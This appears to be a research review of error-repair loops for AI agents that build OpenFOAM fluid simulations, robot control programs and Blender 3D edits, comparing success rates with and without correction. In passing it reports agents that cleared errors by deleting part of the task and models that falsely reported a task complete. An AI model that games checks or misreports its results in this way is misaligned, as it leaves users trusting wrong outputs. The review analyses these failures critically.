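An evaluator can compare a GPU kernel's output with PyTorch's, but a new fluid simulation usually has no known correct answer, because engineers run it to find out how the fluid will behave. Many repair loops in this field therefore stop as soon as the simulation finishes without an error.

A simulation program divides a space, such as the air around a wing, into a mesh of small cells and calculates the pressure and velocity in each one, usually in many small time steps. Most of the systems below use OpenFOAM, a free package that engineers control through text files instead of a graphical interface.

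### The files in an OpenFOAM case

A case is the folder of files that defines one simulation. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmFoam*, list these as the basic ones:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `system/blockMeshDict` | The shape of the region and its mesh |
| `0/U` and `0/p` | Velocity and pressure at the start and at each boundary |
| `constant/transportProperties` | The fluid's viscosity |
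| `system/controlDict` | Run settings, such as the time step and end time |
| `system/fvSchemes` | How to approximate the terms of the equations |
| `system/fvSolution` | How to solve the resulting equations |
| `Allrun` | The commands to run, in order |

The files depend on each other. If the mesh file names a boundary `inlet`, the velocity and pressure files each need an entry for `inlet`. Choosing a turbulence model adds more files, with more entries for every boundary. One missing entry or misspelled name can stop the run.

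### Foam-Agent's correction step

*Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes an OpenFOAM case from a plain-language request, runs `Allrun` and searches the logs for errors. If it finds any, it prompts a language model to act as a reviewer. The prompt contains the error messages, all the case files, the user's request and a similar case from OpenFOAM's tutorials. After a second failure, the prompt also contains the earlier errors and advice, and a request to try a different approach.

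The reviewer writes only advice. A second prompt combines this advice with the files, the errors and the request, and the model returns the full text of every file that needs to change. The system then runs the case again, with up to ten repairs in the main experiments.

Some instructions are very specific. If the error is an undefined keyword such as `div(phi,(p|rho))`, the reviewer must define exactly that keyword and not read the vertical bar as "or". Both prompts also forbid changes to any parameter that the user specified.

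That rule can exclude the easiest repair. One of the paper's example requests is for a box 0.1 metres wide, with 100 cells along each side, a lid moving at 1 metre per second and a time step of 0.001 seconds. Each cell is 0.001 metres wide, so the fluid next to the lid crosses one cell per step, which is about the limit for a stable run with this solver. If the simulation became unstable, halving the time step would be the obvious fix, but the rule excludes it because the user chose the time step.

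Without such a rule, a model can remove an error by removing part of the task. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026), a paper on another simulation system, describes a case from development. Regenerating a whole input file cleared some warnings about an event but also deleted the event, which drove the simulation. The simulator then exited without taking any time steps. That system now limits such repairs to local edits, and ordinary code checks that the required content is still there. Foam-Agent relies only on its instructions. *PhyNiKCE* (2026) repeats the physical requirements in each repair prompt, for up to 30 rounds.

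### From a log line to a corrected file

Kumar (2026), in *IteraSim RAG*, tested a similar loop by deleting the viscosity from a simulation of fluid in a box with a moving lid. The mesh command ran normally, but the solver stopped with this message:

`Entry 'nu' not found in dictionary "constant/transportProperties"`

The message includes the names of the missing entry and the file. The model added `nu 1.5e-5` to that file, and the simulation ran to its end time.

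However, the message doesn't contain the missing value. The model chose roughly the viscosity of air, whereas OpenFOAM's standard tutorial for this problem uses 0.01. The Reynolds number shows how much this matters. It compares the fluid's momentum with its viscosity:

Re = UL/ν,

where U is the lid's speed, L the width of the box and ν the viscosity. With a speed of 1 and a width of 0.1, the tutorial has a Reynolds number of 10 and the repaired case has one of about 6,700. Kumar, who has a financial interest in the system, reports that the repair recovered the standard solution. If the test case originally had the tutorial's viscosity, the repaired run simulates a very different flow, and nothing in the log would reveal it.

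Fixing one file can also expose an error in another. *MetaOpenFOAM* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of turbulence in a box with periodic sides, where fluid that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite one. The first run stopped with `No 'neighbourPatch' provided`, which means one side had no partner specified. The model rewrote the mesh file. The next run stopped because the velocity file had no entry for the side `periodic_x_half0`. The model rewrote that file too, and the third run succeeded.

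Later errors in a log are often consequences of the first, so SwarmFoam returns only the first error and repairs one file at a time. On ten cases with the same language model, SwarmFoam had about the same pass rate as Foam-Agent and used 84% fewer tokens. Yang and colleagues credit the focus on the first error, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

### Results with and without correction

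All three studies switched off the correction step and measured the effect on the percentage of successful runs:

| System and model | Tasks | Without correction | With correction | Repairs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOpenFOAM, GPT-4o | 8 | 27.5 | 85.0 | 20 |
| Foam-Agent 2.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 110 | 56.4 | 88.2 | 10 |
| SwarmFoam, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | about 24 | 84.0 | 20 |

The SwarmFoam paper reports the effect of removing correction only as "a 60% reduction in the pass rate", without specifying whether this means percentage points. With correction, the system passed 21 of the 25 cases. A drop of 60 percentage points would leave six passes, while a relative drop of 60% would leave 8.4, which isn't a whole number. The figure is therefore almost certainly in percentage points, assuming the test used the same model and all 25 cases. The paper's other ablation, however, reports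 a 54.02% drop that fits only a relative fall, from 13 to 6 of the 15 cases with images.

None of the studies compared correction with blind retries, but their figures allow a rough comparison. Chen and colleagues ran each of the eight MetaOpenFOAM tasks ten times without correction, which amounts to ten independent attempts, and five tasks failed every time. With correction, those five succeeded in 40 to 100% of runs, and two always succeeded, after an average of just over two repairs. Extra attempts alone therefore can't explain the gain.

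The temperature of 0.01 made those attempts nearly identical, so more varied ones might have done better. Temperature also affected the repairs. On a task about heat in a closed cavity, the model kept repeating its errors, and raising the temperature to 0.5 increased the success rate from 40% to 90%, but on the periodic box the same change lowered the rate from 100% to 30%.

Foam-Agent used about 315,000 tokens per task without correction and 332,000 with it. Over 110 tasks, correction solved 35 more, while the extra tokens would have been enough for only about six fresh attempts, which could solve six more tasks at most. (The published averages may leave out tasks that failed after ten repairs, but including those would still allow only about 15 fresh attempts.) By the same calculation, SwarmFoam's correction step solved 15 more cases with the tokens of about 11 fresh attempts.

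In the experiments with short Python functions, blind retries usually used fewer tokens than repair. For a fluid simulation, a fresh attempt requires planning and writing a dozen or more files, while a repair may change only one.

Correction still depended on the model having the right information. Without its database of tutorials, MetaOpenFOAM passed no tasks, even though it averaged 19 repairs per run. But in Foam-Agent, correction made up for a poorer first attempt. Showing the model the files it had already written raised the success rate by 8 to 12 points without correction, but by less than two points with correction.

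### What general coding agents could repair

*A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) tested OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, with the model MiniMax-M2.1. On nine tasks close to OpenFOAM tutorials, the agent completed four with its usual prompt and all nine with a prompt that told it to copy the closest tutorial, change as little as possible and repair the first error in the log. It could read logs and make repairs with both prompts, so much of the improvement probably came from starting with a working case.

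The agent could usually repair missing files, wrong settings and syntax errors from the logs. One run stopped with the error `Unknown mixture type perfectGas`, and the log listed `pureMixture` as the supported option. Replacing `perfectGas` with `pureMixture` fixed the crash. As with the missing `math` import described earlier, the message gave almost all the information needed for the repair.

Mesh problems were much harder. Four tasks required the fluid to flow past one or more obstacles, and MiniMax produced a usable mesh for only one of them. Two of the other meshes lacked the required obstacle. The third came from a tutorial, and the model didn't move the cylinder to the requested position. Flow through an empty channel is a valid simulation, so a missing obstacle doesn't cause OpenFOAM to report an error. GPT-5.2, the stronger model, completed all four tasks, which suggests that it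 avoided mistakes that the logs couldn't have helped it repair.

Simulations of high-speed combustion failed more visibly. In preliminary attempts, the solver often crashed or its values grew without limit, and edits based on the logs didn't reliably lead to a stable set-up. Xiao and colleagues give no success rate for these attempts. A log may show that the temperature reached an impossible value, but the cause could be the mesh, the time step, the chemistry or the numerical method.

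By September 2026, a general agent could solve most of the standard tasks. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on the 110 tasks of FoamBench, the same benchmark that Foam-Agent used. They limited how many OpenFOAM commands the agent could run:

| Commands allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
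| Tasks solved (%) | 0.9 | 71.8 | 77.3 | 90.0 | 96.4 |

Repair accounts for only part of the 24.6-point rise from 71.8% to 96.4%, though Shi and Zhang attribute the rise to it. Nearly every task needs at least two commands, one to build the mesh and one to run the solver, but some need more. For example, some also need `setFields`, which sets different starting values in different parts of the region, such as water in one corner of a tank. A limit of two commands makes such a task impossible even if the agent makes no mistakes.

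Requiring the agent to read the relevant tutorial first raised its score from 80.9% to 96.4%. Telling it to reflect on the files before running them made no difference.

### A completed run with the wrong physics

Foam-Agent's 88.2% is the share of cases that ran successfully. Yue and colleagues compared some results with reference solutions, but only by eye, and in a later version of the paper they describe checking the results, not just whether the case runs, as future work. SwarmFoam also counts completed runs, with a visual check of a few standard flows. MetaOpenFOAM's standard is stricter because a person must confirm that the case meets every requirement. In a test without the tutorial database, one MetaOpenFOAM run reached the end with an arbitrary cube in place of the requested geometry, which would have counted as a success if completion were the only criterion.

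Two of the studies measured the difference from a reference solution. Xiao and colleagues used the normalised mean squared error for the nine tutorial-like tasks. This measure scales the squared differences between two flows by the size of the reference values. Seven of the nine tasks scored below 0.1, which on the usual definition still allows typical deviations of about 30%. They didn't report this measure for the obstacle tasks.

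Shi and Zhang required the error on each FoamBench task to be below a set threshold. They compare their 96.4% with Foam-Agent's 88.2%, but the two scores are based on different standards, and Foam-Agent ran on a much older model. Many tasks are also variations on tutorials, so an agent that copies the right tutorial is already close to the reference.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EasyFoam*, measured the gap between completed and acceptable runs. An accepted case had to finish, pass numerical checks such as stability, and meet the task's requirements for physical results, such as agreement with a reference value. All four systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 126 FoamBench tasks:

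| System | Completed | Passed numerical checks | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 36 | 29 | 6 |
| Foam-Agent | 75 | 46 | 5 |
| ChatCFD | 44 | 41 | 21 |
| EasyFoam | 123 | 94 | 52 |

Foam-Agent completed far more cases than ChatCFD but had fewer than a quarter as many acceptable ones. EasyFoam completed 72 of the 100 harder tasks that Yin and colleagues wrote. Six of its results were accepted, while the other systems had none accepted.

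These figures may exaggerate how often the physics was wrong. A check fails if the agent didn't save the evidence for it, so a correct flow with a missing measurement counts as unacceptable. The success rate also depends heavily on the standard used. In Shi and Zhang's test, which counted a task as solved if the result matched the reference flow, an agent with DeepSeek V4 solved 89.3% of 110 FoamBench tasks, while EasyFoam had 41.3% accepted on a slightly larger set.

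EasyFoam's loop continues after the solver finishes. It also returns failed numerical and physical checks as feedback, finds the earliest stage that could be at fault and reruns everything after it. Checks that need the reference solution are hidden from the agent, like hidden tests for ordinary code, so the loop can check results only against the requirements in the request and general physical rules.

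Kumar describes ChatCFD's evaluator as including rules of this kind, such as checking that the flow conserves mass and momentum. Kumar cites scores of 82.1% for completed runs and 68.1% for physical accuracy on 315 cases. Conservation checks can catch a faulty calculation, but they can't detect that a simulation left out a cylinder, because flow through an empty channel also conserves mass.

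## Robot and 3D programs that run but miss the goal

Code "carries out a wrong goal or assumption as faithfully as a right one", according to the survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026). A robot program can finish without an error even though the gripper closed on empty air, because every function returned normally. Similarly, a script that builds a 3D chair can leave the legs floating beside the seat without raising an error. The fluid simulations that finished with an obstacle missing were a similar case.

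These robot programs call ready-made functions that find an object in a camera image, move the arm or close the gripper. An early system, Code as Policies, wrote its program once and never revised it, as *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out. Newer systems work in rounds, but the scene usually stays as the last program left it. If the first program knocks over a can, the second has to pick it up while it is lying on its side. A true blind retry would need someone to reset the scene first.

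### Ten models in the Embodied Agent Arena

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested ten models that can read images as well as text. Their collection of 1,000 cases, the Embodied Agent Arena, includes 182 simulated manipulation tasks, such as stacking cubes or opening a drawer, that have a clear pass or fail. Each model had one run at each task. Between rounds of that run, it received error messages, images or data about the scene, and the results of any checks the simulator offers, such as whether the gripper is holding something. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 47.8% of the tasks, Gemini 4 Argon 44.0% and GPT-6 Astra 41.8%. Qwen 3.8 Max scored lowest, at 9.3%.

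The most detailed results come from CALVIN, a set of tasks in which the robot has to reach five goals in order. Ten models each attempted ten sequences. Of the 100 runs, 60 reached the first goal, 25 reached the third and nine reached the fifth.

| CALVIN runs | Number | Completed all five goals |
|---|---|---|
| At least one code error | 65 | 3 |
| No code error | 30 | 6 |
| No code error, progress not recorded | 5 | 0 |

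In 62 of the 65 runs with an error, the model later wrote a program that ran without one. But programs that ran without errors rarely completed the task. Of the 30 runs without any code error, 24 failed, and 11 of those didn't even reach the first goal.

Code errors may still have done some harm. Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the only models to succeed in runs without an error, together completed 6 of their 13 error-free runs but only 1 of their 7 runs with an error. These numbers are small, and difficult sequences may also produce more errors. But each error uses up a round. Qwen 3.8 Max had errors in 103 of its 200 rounds, nearly all syntax errors, so errors wasted or cut short about half its chances to move the robot.

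The limit on rounds also differed between models. Seven had 16 or 20 rounds per CALVIN sequence. The three that Huang and colleagues added later had 40 and received a camera image in every round, so the study can't show whether the images helped.

### Lost blocks and imaginary seats

Changes in the physical scene can undo a model's progress. In one CALVIN sequence, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tried to carry a block, but the block's measured height fell back to about 2 cm, so the robot had probably dropped it. The model was still trying to retrieve the block from round 17 to round 27. It completed the sequence in round 37, past the limits for the other seven models, while Opus 5.5 needed 18 rounds.

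In another task, DeepSeek had to place a sphere on a support. It brought the gripper to within 2.8 mm of its target position, but four later checks returned `is_grasped=false`, and the sphere had rolled or slid away from where it started. Here the feedback revealed the failure, but the model still couldn't recover.

A partly satisfied goal can also be misleading. To plug in a charger, the robot had to bring it within 0.5 cm and 11.5 degrees of the correct position, and all ten models failed. Four met the angle requirement, but three of those left the charger exactly 15.94 cm from its target, which suggests that they never moved it and that its starting angle was already good enough.

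Models also ended runs after wrongly reporting success. Eight tasks asked a simulated person to find a piece of furniture and sit on it. Gemini 4 Argon got within 20 cm and issued the sit command in seven of them, but no model completed any. On one of these tasks, both Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek reported that they were seated and ended the run. The simulator's check was hidden from them, so they received no feedback that this was false.

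*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also did not tell agents whether they had completed the task. The agents received camera images, contact reports and the outcome of each movement, and had three separate runs at each of 25 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73.3% of its runs and solved 22 tasks (88%) at least once. Claude Opus 5, in the researchers' own agent software, succeeded in 49.3% of its runs and solved 76% of the tasks at least once. Starting over twice therefore added about 15 percentage points for Astra and 27 for Opus, beyond any gain from revision within each run. Outside a simulator, someone would have to reset the scene and recognise which run had worked to get this benefit.

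### 3D edits that build the wrong shape

Resetting is easy in 3D modelling because a script rebuilds the whole object each time. *3DCodeEdit* (2026) uses Blender, a free 3D package that runs Python scripts. Each of its 2,592 tasks gives the model one of 108 programs and an instruction to change the object. The changes range from moving one part to reorganising the whole structure. The evaluator renders the original and edited objects from six sides. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, checks the images against a checklist that covers each requested change and the parts that should stay the same. Gemini agreed with a human on 90.4% of 210 sample items.

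On average across 17 models, 87.0% of the edited programs ran and rendered, but only 37.1% passed the checklist. For Opus 5.5, the best model, the figures were 99.3% and 69.9%, so an error message could have helped with fewer than one in forty of its failures.

In one edit meant to tilt a rail backward, the model added a rotation that looked right, but a later step in the program combined with it and tilted the rail forward. Mistakes in predicting the resulting shape made up 18% of failures among the weakest models but about 40% among the two strongest groups, because the stronger models made fewer other mistakes.

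### Rereading, looking and being reviewed

The researchers then ran repair loops of up to eight rounds on 312 of the tasks. All of them returned crash messages, and they differed in what else the editing model received:

- **Rereading:** its own program, with an instruction to correct any faults.
- **Renders:** the same, plus images of the result.
- **Verdicts:** a separate reviewer's list of which requirements passed and failed.
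- **Descriptions:** the same list, plus what the reviewer saw in the images and advice on what to change.
- **Self-review:** descriptions written by the editing model itself in a separate conversation.

The reviewer was GPT-6 Luna, except when Luna was the editor and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed its work. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Editor | First attempt | Rereading | Renders | Self-review | Verdicts | Descriptions |
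|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 75.6 | 85.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.6 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 83.3 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.6 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 69.9 | 67.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36.9 | 42.6 | 49.7 | 61.5 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 26.0 | 31.4 | 33.0 | 37.2 | 43.6 | 50.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4 | 15.4 | no image input | 15.1 | 17.9 | 22.8 |

Some of the gain from rereading probably came from the crash messages. About 5% of Sol's first programs didn't run, and its score rose by 6.8 points. Nearly all of Opus's programs ran, and its score rose by only 0.7.

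Seeing the renders improved scores over rereading by between 0.3 points for Sonnet and 7.1 points for Luna. A reviewer's descriptions then added 9 to 17 points over the renders. gpt-oss-120b can't read images, so it could learn what its code had built only from the descriptions. They raised its score from 14.4% to 22.8%, a gain of 26 tasks.

In one task, Luna had to turn an armchair into a rocking chair. Its program was valid, but the two curved rockers ran from left to right, so the chair would have rocked sideways. In a separate conversation, Luna reviewed images of the chair and detected the error in the view from below. Its feedback was to turn the rockers to run from front to back, and the next version passed the review.

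In earlier experiments, critiques of code helped little when the model writing them wasn't given the answer. The reviewer in *3DCodeEdit* wasn't given the scoring checklist either, and wrote its own from the instruction. But it was given images of the result, which show things that are hard to tell from the code. When several models judged edits from the code instead of the images, their agreement with the human fell by 4 to 10 points.

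A model didn't have to be good at editing to be a useful reviewer. Luna solved only 36.9% of the tasks on its first attempt, yet its descriptions helped Sol and Opus about as much as their own reviews did. Qwen did much better with Luna as reviewer than when it reviewed its own work.

### Why strong models stopped too early

When Sol, Opus and Sonnet checked their own renders, they averaged 0.3 to 0.6 revisions per task, compared with 2.7 to 3.8 when they had a reviewer's descriptions. Sol averaged 0.3, so it revised at most 30% of its programs, yet its score rose by 11.3 points over the first attempt. Its revisions were evidently good, but it accepted the first version too often, and 24% of the edits were still wrong at the end.

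These models could detect many of the faults they had missed. Sol scored 83.0% with self-review, up from 76.0% with the ordinary check. Both used the same model and the same kind of images, so the gain came from the procedure. In the ordinary check, the model was told to look over its work and return the program unchanged if it found nothing to fix. In the review, it listed the requirements and checked each one in a separate call, with an instruction to find out whether the program failed to meet it. The study doesn't show whether the fresh conversation, the sceptical instruction or the larger number of calls mattered most.

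This also makes rereading a weak control for extra attempts. The strong models hardly used their eight rounds when rereading, but a reviewer made them continue. Comparing verdicts with descriptions is a better test, because both kept the editor working. Sol made fewer revisions with descriptions than with verdicts (2.8 versus 3.4) but scored ten points higher, so the content of the descriptions mattered. For Opus, descriptions added only 1.3 points over verdicts, so learning which requirements had failed was nearly as useful. No condition gave the editors eight independent attempts, so the gain from retrying alone is unknown.

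### Feedback compared with extra reasoning

Another way to spend more computation is to let the model reason for longer before it writes anything. The repair loops used a medium setting. At higher settings, the models' best scores from a single attempt were:

| Model | Medium reasoning | Best setting tested | Medium, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 74.7 | 85.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.6 | 72.1 | 83.0 |
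| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.6 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36.9 | 54.2 | 65.7 |

*3DCodeEdit* concludes that feedback helps more than longer reasoning. This is true for three of these models, but Sonnet solved eight more tasks with longer reasoning than with a reviewer.

The methods also use different numbers of tokens. Sol wrote about 7,800 tokens per attempt at the medium setting. If each revision took as many, an average task with descriptions took about 30,000, not counting the reviewer's text. Sol's best single attempts took 13,600. At the maximum setting, Sol used 25,600 tokens but its score fell to 70.5%, so more reasoning probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

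Giving the model a rendering tool and letting it decide when to stop worked less well than using a reviewer. As a coding agent with up to nine renders, Sol scored 74.7%. Luna scored 34.6%, slightly below its score from a single attempt. Adding self-review after the agents had finished raised Sol's score to 84.9% and Luna's to 59.6%.

### Images, descriptions and contact reports

The most direct comparison of feedback for robots is *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models from 2024 and 2025 on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg, with 100 trials per condition. Most models succeeded more often when they received printed output and error messages than when they wrote a single program. Adding a raw camera image after each round lowered success rates again. Success rates were highest when, instead of the image, the models received a text description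 from a separate model of what had changed in the scene and whether the task was complete.

Fu and colleagues suspect that models rarely learn to combine code with pictures of its physical effects. Images did help in *3DCodeEdit*, but its models were newer and its renders showed the whole object from six fixed sides. Text worked better than images in both studies. In the robot study, however, the text condition also gave the model a description of the scene before it wrote its first program, so some of the advantage may come from better first attempts. Neither study included a placebo, such as the mismatched instructions that worked equally well in Aphale and Singh's robot simulations.

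Looking at an image again can lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. In a side experiment, Huang and colleagues let two models reconsider their answers to 18 questions about where things are in a picture. One of them, Qwen 3.5 27B, corrected one wrong answer but changed two correct answers to wrong ones. When it was also shown enlarged sections of the pictures, it corrected two and got four wrong that it had previously answered correctly. With measurements from specialist vision tools, it finished with one more correct answer than it started with, though that condition also allowed more responses.

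Programs can also produce some of the missing feedback. In *CaP-X*, successful models that received no images had their programs print the estimated positions of objects and check, for example, that one cube was higher than another before treating them as stacked. Such a check can catch a missed grasp that raises no error, as long as the position estimates are right.

The value of contact reports is harder to judge because none of these studies compared runs with and without them. Lyu and colleagues gave contact reports to every agent, and success still ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%.
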